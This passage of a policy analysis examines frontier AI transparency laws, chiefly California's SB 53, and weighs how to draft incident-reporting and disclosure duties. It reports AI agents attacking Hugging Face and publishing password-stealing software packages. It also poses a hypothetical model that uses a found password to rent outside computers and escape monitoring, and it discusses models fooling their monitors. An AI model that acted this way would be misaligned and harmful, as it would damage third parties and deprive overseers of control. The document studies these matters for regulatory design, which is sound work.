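
Officials have acted mostly under older and more general laws. On 3 August 2026, 15 state attorneys general, none from California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, and asked it to stop internal tests of advanced hacking until it could run them safely. The material included internal reviews, staff complaints and records of earlier intrusions, which is well beyond what SB 53 requires developers to publish.

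California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. Florida's Attorney General went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models unless it meets conditions that include third-party oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

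On 16 November California sued OpenAI. Bonta's office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the claims as public nuisance and "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. The central accusation concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not a late or missing report under SB 53. The suit may still reveal more than the disclosure law has, since a court can order a company to hand over internal documents.

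These actions make p in the decision rule hard to estimate. A developer now knows that a serious incident can lead to subpoenas and a lawsuit. It has much less reason to expect a penalty for a thin framework or an incomplete report on a new model, because no public action has yet tested those duties.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers and demand information from them since 2 August 2026. Developers that follow the EU's code must send the regulator each framework update within five business days. The Commission may therefore know which commitments companies have changed, even when the companies have not disclosed the changes publicly.

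Governor Newsom signed two more bills on AI safeguards in 2026 and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Any change in disclosure from now on may therefore result from the attack, the lawsuit or the newer bills as much as from the original text of SB 53.

### What one year of evidence can show

SB 53 applied to every large frontier developer on the same day, and the companies below its thresholds are too different to serve as a comparison group. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, build much cheaper models and were already more open.

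Given the timing, the laws are the most likely reason that the three training-data statements and Anthropic's compliance framework exist. On the four measures of openness, this is good evidence about arrival but weak evidence about informativeness, because two of the three data statements contained little.

Safety frameworks are poor evidence even of whether the laws led developers to publish, because twelve developers already had them. Summaries of risk assessments from companies that published none in 2025 would be better evidence. If the next edition of the transparency index keeps its indicator for these summaries unchanged, and Google, Meta and xAI gain the point while companies outside SB 53 don't, it will be fair to give the law part of the credit.

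Ziosi and her co-authors say SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and they conclude that California still needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. The July attack is informative on that point even without a control group, because a single case can show that a clause leaves out the kind of event legislators had in mind, though not how often the clause works.

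## Applying the evidence to the drafting of a frontier AI law

California may rewrite parts of SB 53 in 2027. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom released recommendations on 18 November 2026 that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards. The recommendations don't bind the legislature, but Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. The drafters will have one year of evidence about AI developers and decades about county offices, hospitals and oil companies.

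A finding from another setting carries over only if the mechanism behind it would also operate among a few large, technically expert companies. For example, emails that named the FOI law got many more replies from English parish councils, probably because they alerted part-time clerks to a legal duty. A frontier developer's lawyers don't need that alert, so a drafter can't expect a similar gain. The hospital price rule is more relevant because anyone could detect a breach by looking at a hospital's website, and anyone can look at a developer's website too.

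### Which features carry over

In this table, "likely" means that the mechanism should operate among frontier developers. Some of the original findings were weak, and a rating of "likely" doesn't make them stronger.

| Feature | Mechanism elsewhere | Among frontier developers | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-shifting | Requesters can afford to sue over a refusal | Members of the public have no right to the documents, so they can't sue for them | No equivalent |
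| Independent oversight office | Officials investigate and give orders | Officials would need rare technical skills | Doubtful |
| Fixed deadline for a report on a new model | Anyone can see that the date has passed | A public release has a visible date | Likely |
| Fixed deadline for an incident report | The same | Often only the developer knows when it learned of the incident | Doubtful |
| Exact template | Readers can see which answers are missing | Readers can compare a few companies question by question, but can't check most answers | Likely for completeness, doubtful for accuracy |
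| Justified and reviewable redactions | An official can reject a weak claim of secrecy | Officials would have few documents to review, but would struggle to judge technical claims | Doubtful, unless the law also narrows what can be secret |
| Coverage set by a measurable threshold | Outsiders can work out who has to comply | Computing and revenue may be private, but there are few candidates and two states will publish registers | Likely |
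| Fines scaled to turnover | Managers compare the possible fine with the cost of complying | Owners bear the fine and can replace the managers | Likely, if an authority can prove a breach |
| Outside groups that read the reports | Experts find failures, publicise them and go to court | Such groups already find and publicise failures, but can't sue over them under these laws | Likely for exposure, no equivalent for lawsuits |

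The American FOI studies support fee-shifting more strongly than any other clause, but a frontier AI law has almost nowhere to apply it. The closest equivalent is SB 53's award of legal fees to employees who win a retaliation case. California's recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, which might let more people use that award. A legislature could also let outside groups sue over a missing report and recover their costs. This would recreate the FOI mechanism for omissions that outsiders can see, but it would do little about false statements in a complete report, because a group without access to the company's files would rarely know that it had a case.

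In oil and gas, Wyoming required officials to approve secrecy claims, yet most forms still contained one. California did better by separating the names of the chemicals, which a well's neighbours wanted to know, from the product each one belonged to, which a competitor could copy. A drafter can try the same with AI by requiring developers to publish their test results but letting them keep the methods confidential. This won't always work, because the informative part of a security system's description may also be the part that helps an attacker.

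A frontier AI law would cover only a few companies, so a regulator could station examiners at each one, which no state could do for every county office under FOI law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, proposes a team of examiners for frontier developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. But examiners who deal with the same few companies may come to depend on their goodwill. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's panel suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who checks them.

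A computing threshold can stop covering the right companies even if it remains easy to measure. ARI points out that more efficient training may let models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations match today's best. Meanwhile, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. ARI would add a spending test of $100 million a year on training and have the regulator review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule.

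### An incident clause at three levels of detail

The duty to report incidents shows how much the wording can change. A drafter could write it as an open standard:

> A frontier developer shall promptly report any serious safety incident involving its models.

Or the drafter could list events:

> A frontier developer shall report each of these events, even if nobody suffers harm:
>
> - someone gains access to, copies or alters the weights of an unreleased model without permission
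> - a model gets around a control that the developer has placed on it
> - a model carries out a cyberattack on its own
> - a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure

An extended list would keep those four events and add a general clause and deadlines:

> The developer shall also report any other event, including a near miss, that it believes is material to public safety, public health or national security. It shall send a first report within 72 hours after any employee has facts that support a reasonable belief that a reportable event has occurred, and an account of the causes within 30 days after that. These duties apply to all the developer's models, including those in training.

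The events and the general clause follow amendments to SB 53 that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, recommends alongside its publication *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The 72-hour period and its starting point follow the Illinois law. LawAI would also require reports of any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributes to in one of the catastrophic-risk categories, however few people are affected.

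Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to run experiments overnight. On 1 June the model finds a password in a shared file, rents computers from an outside cloud company and works on them for nine hours, beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring. The rental costs $40,000. An automated alert goes off that night, an engineer reads it on 3 June, and a team confirms what happened on 19 June. That day, the team also discovers from the logs that the model can give accurate help with growing a dangerous virus, although earlier tests had indicated that it couldn't.

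SB 53 as it stands would probably require no report of either event, because nobody came to harm and the model didn't deceive its developer. The three drafts would have these results:

| Draft | The unmonitored run | The discovery about the virus | Latest date the developer could argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | Some time after 19 June |
| List of events | Covered if the model got around a control | Not covered | None stated |
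| Extended list | Covered if the model got around a control, or if the developer thinks the run material | Covered if the developer thinks it material | 6 June for the run, 22 June for the discovery |

The open standard could cover the most events. A cautious developer would report both of these under it, but a reluctant one would call the run a billing problem and the discovery an ordinary research finding. To win a penalty, the state would have to persuade a court that both were "serious", with no earlier cases to cite.

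The EU has already had trouble with an unclear reporting trigger. Its legislators wrote the AI Act's definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems, then extended the Act to general-purpose models without adapting the definition. The definition includes serious harm to property, which LawAI says people appear to read as physical property, so a cyberattack that breaks no equipment may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face but did not report an episode in May, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. OpenAI may also have considered the May episode less serious, and two incidents at one company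 are too few to show which explanation is right.

With the list of events, the state no longer has to prove that an event was serious. The developer's best defence in the invented case is that it had never forbidden the model to use passwords it found, so the model bypassed no control. The drafting is flawed because a developer that sets fewer controls will have fewer breaches to report. A drafter could reduce the problem by naming the outcome instead, such as a model running on computers that its developer has not authorised. Nothing on the list resembles the discovery about the virus, which may well be the more important of the two events.

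The general clause in the extended list is meant for cases like that. LawAI argues that a broad duty creates little legal uncertainty if it depends on what the developer itself believes to be material. That is true for the developer, which knows what it believes, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the staff thought, probably from internal messages or a whistleblower. The law could instead require developers to report anything that "a reasonable developer" would consider material. Prosecutors could then rely on outside experts, but developers would again have to guess what a court would decide. The subjective wording seems better for near misses, where the aim is to collect information and penalties matter less, as long as the important events are on the list.

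A developer could still avoid the 72-hour deadline by leaving alerts unread. In the example, the deadline runs from 3 June, two days after the alarm. If it ran from the alarm, the developer would have to investigate every false alarm within three days and might make its monitoring less sensitive. LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. "Reasonable" is another open standard, but it may be the best a drafter can do, because the right procedure depends on how a company uses its models.

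The last sentence of the extended list addresses a problem with SB 53 that the July attack exposed. SB 53 covers incidents that involve a "frontier model", but according to LawAI, no public data confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. If the duty covers all of a frontier developer's models, the developer cannot argue that an incident is exempt because the model fell below the threshold.

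The follow-up account may matter more than the speed of the first report. SB 53 requires only the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. Developers don't have to update the report. California's recommendations would shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters reports, and expand what developers have to report. The expansion is more valuable, since a 48-hour deadline doesn't apply to events that the definition leaves out. LawAI also proposes letting the state's emergency office demand records and testimony, and requiring developers to preserve evidence for five years. Without such powers, officials could receive a prompt report but have no way to check it.

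### Flexible frameworks, minimum standards and specified content

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report, defends SB 53's basic design. Ziosi and her co-authors write that lawmakers may lock in ineffective policies if they act too soon and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They propose that companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, while public bodies get better at verifying the companies' claims. In *Regulating the Frontier*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, Bailey (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

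Critics reply that flexible frameworks set no minimum and give the public too little to verify. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 produces "disclosure of intentions" when the public needs verified compliance.

ARI's blueprint would let a federal regulator set minimum standards for safety frameworks. It separates compliance assurance, which means checking whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which means checking whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit covers compliance. Only an adequacy check would catch a developer that follows a weak framework, and ARI would never delegate that judgment to a private company.

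These positions differ mainly over whether anyone yet knows what an adequate framework is. ARI thinks a regulator can work it out from developers' published commitments, the government's own technical analysis and independent research, and then raise the minimum over time. But if a developer shows that a stronger safeguard is feasible, the next round of standards may require it. Some developers would welcome that, since their competitors would have to match them, but others might keep quiet about a costly safeguard.

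Research on disclosure laws can show whether companies answer exact questions, but not how much risk a framework should allow, so it can't settle this disagreement. A drafter who doubts that anyone can define an adequate framework can still require every developer to answer the same questions.

Charnock and colleagues propose such questions for models in internal use, and either a flexible law or a stricter one could include them. Besides human review and unsupervised running time, they would ask what share of a company's internal computing for running models goes to these models, whether staff have tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors, which uses the company prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access. They define the models by the work they do, such as training other models or maintaining core infrastructure. This definition would cover a public model that does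 the same sensitive work inside the company, which a clause limited to unreleased models would miss.

ARI would require similar facts in confidential quarterly filings, with an extra filing within four business days of a material change in how far AI research is automated. It prefers figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work, and would use the company's own estimates of researcher hours saved only as a supplement. California's panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Internal use looks like a good place to try exact questions because companies can count much of what the questions would cover, while outsiders can observe almost none of it.

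### Keeping the details up to date

Bailey's argument about the pace of change is an old objection to detailed rules. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, warned against mandating transparency in a "rigid, overly prescriptive fashion" because developers update some systems weekly or even daily.

The objection applies much more to named tests than to lasting facts such as a model's release date. A legislature can therefore put the lasting duty in the statute and let an agency update the details. Under ARI's proposal for quarterly filings, the statute would set broad categories, and regulations would set the subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines. LawAI similarly proposes letting California's emergency office add types of reportable incident. At present, only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions.

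Suppose a statute requires large developers to answer an agency's questions every three months about their internal use of AI. In the first year, the agency asks for scores on two programming tests. When the best models approach the maximum score on one of them, the agency adds a harder test and keeps the old one for two more rounds, so that readers can relate the new scores to the old ones. Charnock and colleagues would instead ask for scores on "a few public benchmarks" that the developer considers especially relevant. Their wording never needs updating, but it lets each company choose tests that make its models look good.

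Delegation costs money and requires staff who understand the subject. When EU countries adopted the same securities directives, those with weak regulators gained little, and an AI agency without technical staff would probably do no better. ARI asks for dedicated funding and suggests the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. Private verifiers could take on some of the work, but there may not be enough of them. The opinionated newsletter Amuse on X warns in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that a few licensed firms could become a bottleneck for the whole industry. It reports that the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would have the Government Accountability Office examine the market for verifiers every year.

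A statute should also provide for an agency that falls behind on updating its questions. If the last set remains in force until the agency replaces it, developers will have to answer outdated questions, which is better than answering none. Separate agencies could also update their lists in inconsistent ways. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states and countries already disagree on key definitions and scope, so agencies in California and New York should coordinate their questions.

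Companies can also influence the agency, because it needs their expertise to write sensible questions and they have an incentive to suggest easy ones. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, argues that a single licensing body would concentrate too much power and face political pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents. He prefers to have private organisations do much of the verification, although they would face commercial pressure.

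California's relations with the industry are already close. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes the state as "largely aligned" with the companies it regulates, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both of its new bills on independent verification. Since *Trust but Verify* was written, one of its writers has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. This doesn't prove undue influence, because companies sometimes endorse good rules and few people know this field well. But regulators will often have to negotiate with former colleagues.

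A drafter can limit the damage from lobbying. ARI would let the regulator add subjects to safety frameworks but never remove those in the statute, and would not let the required safety margins fall from one cycle to the next. A looser rule seems better for a list of questions, because a ban on removing any would also protect the useless ones and make the reports longer every year. The agency could replace any question, but would have to keep at least one on each subject in the statute and publish its reasons along with the companies' comments.

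### Dangerous and proprietary information

Charnock and colleagues accept that detailed information about safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. They propose the same solution as for commercial secrets, which is to give the public summaries and give regulators and trusted outsiders the details.

For the question about fooling monitors, a developer could publish how many attempts its staff made and how many succeeded. It would also give the regulator the prompts that worked. A competitor or attacker would learn little from the success rate alone, though if the rate were very high, an attacker could infer that the monitor was worth testing. In that case, the developer could reasonably delay publishing the result until it had fixed the weakness.

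Export controls offer a partial precedent. De Mooy (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026) points out that the US government has for decades published the technical thresholds at which its rules apply, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. This is a good reason to publish what triggers a duty under an AI law. It is less helpful in deciding whether to publish a developer's test results, because an export threshold does not reveal the weaknesses of a particular product.

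Confidential filing withholds information from the outside groups that have found many of the problems with developers' frameworks so far. ARI would exempt its proposed filings on automated research from FOI requests and require public summaries only in the category that covers safety, evaluation and oversight. Under California's recommendations, independent verifiers would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could then check a company's redactions, which they can't do now unless they obtain the full text some other way. The public would see nothing more unless officials could also order publication.

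A drafter should also separate dangerous information from embarrassing information. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't remove the risk to a developer's reputation, especially if the developer lets models work with little supervision. But readers need to know such facts, and SB 53 rightly doesn't list embarrassment as a ground for redaction. ARI would instead reassure developers by ensuring that no company is penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, though it could still face consequences for the conduct it disclosed.

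Too much secrecy can leave a danger in place. If one developer's model escapes through a flaw in software that its competitors also use, those competitors need to know quickly. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with the Governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but LawAI notes that it doesn't let them share the reports with other affected developers. LawAI would allow confidential alerts to those developers, so they could fix the flaw before the public learned of it.
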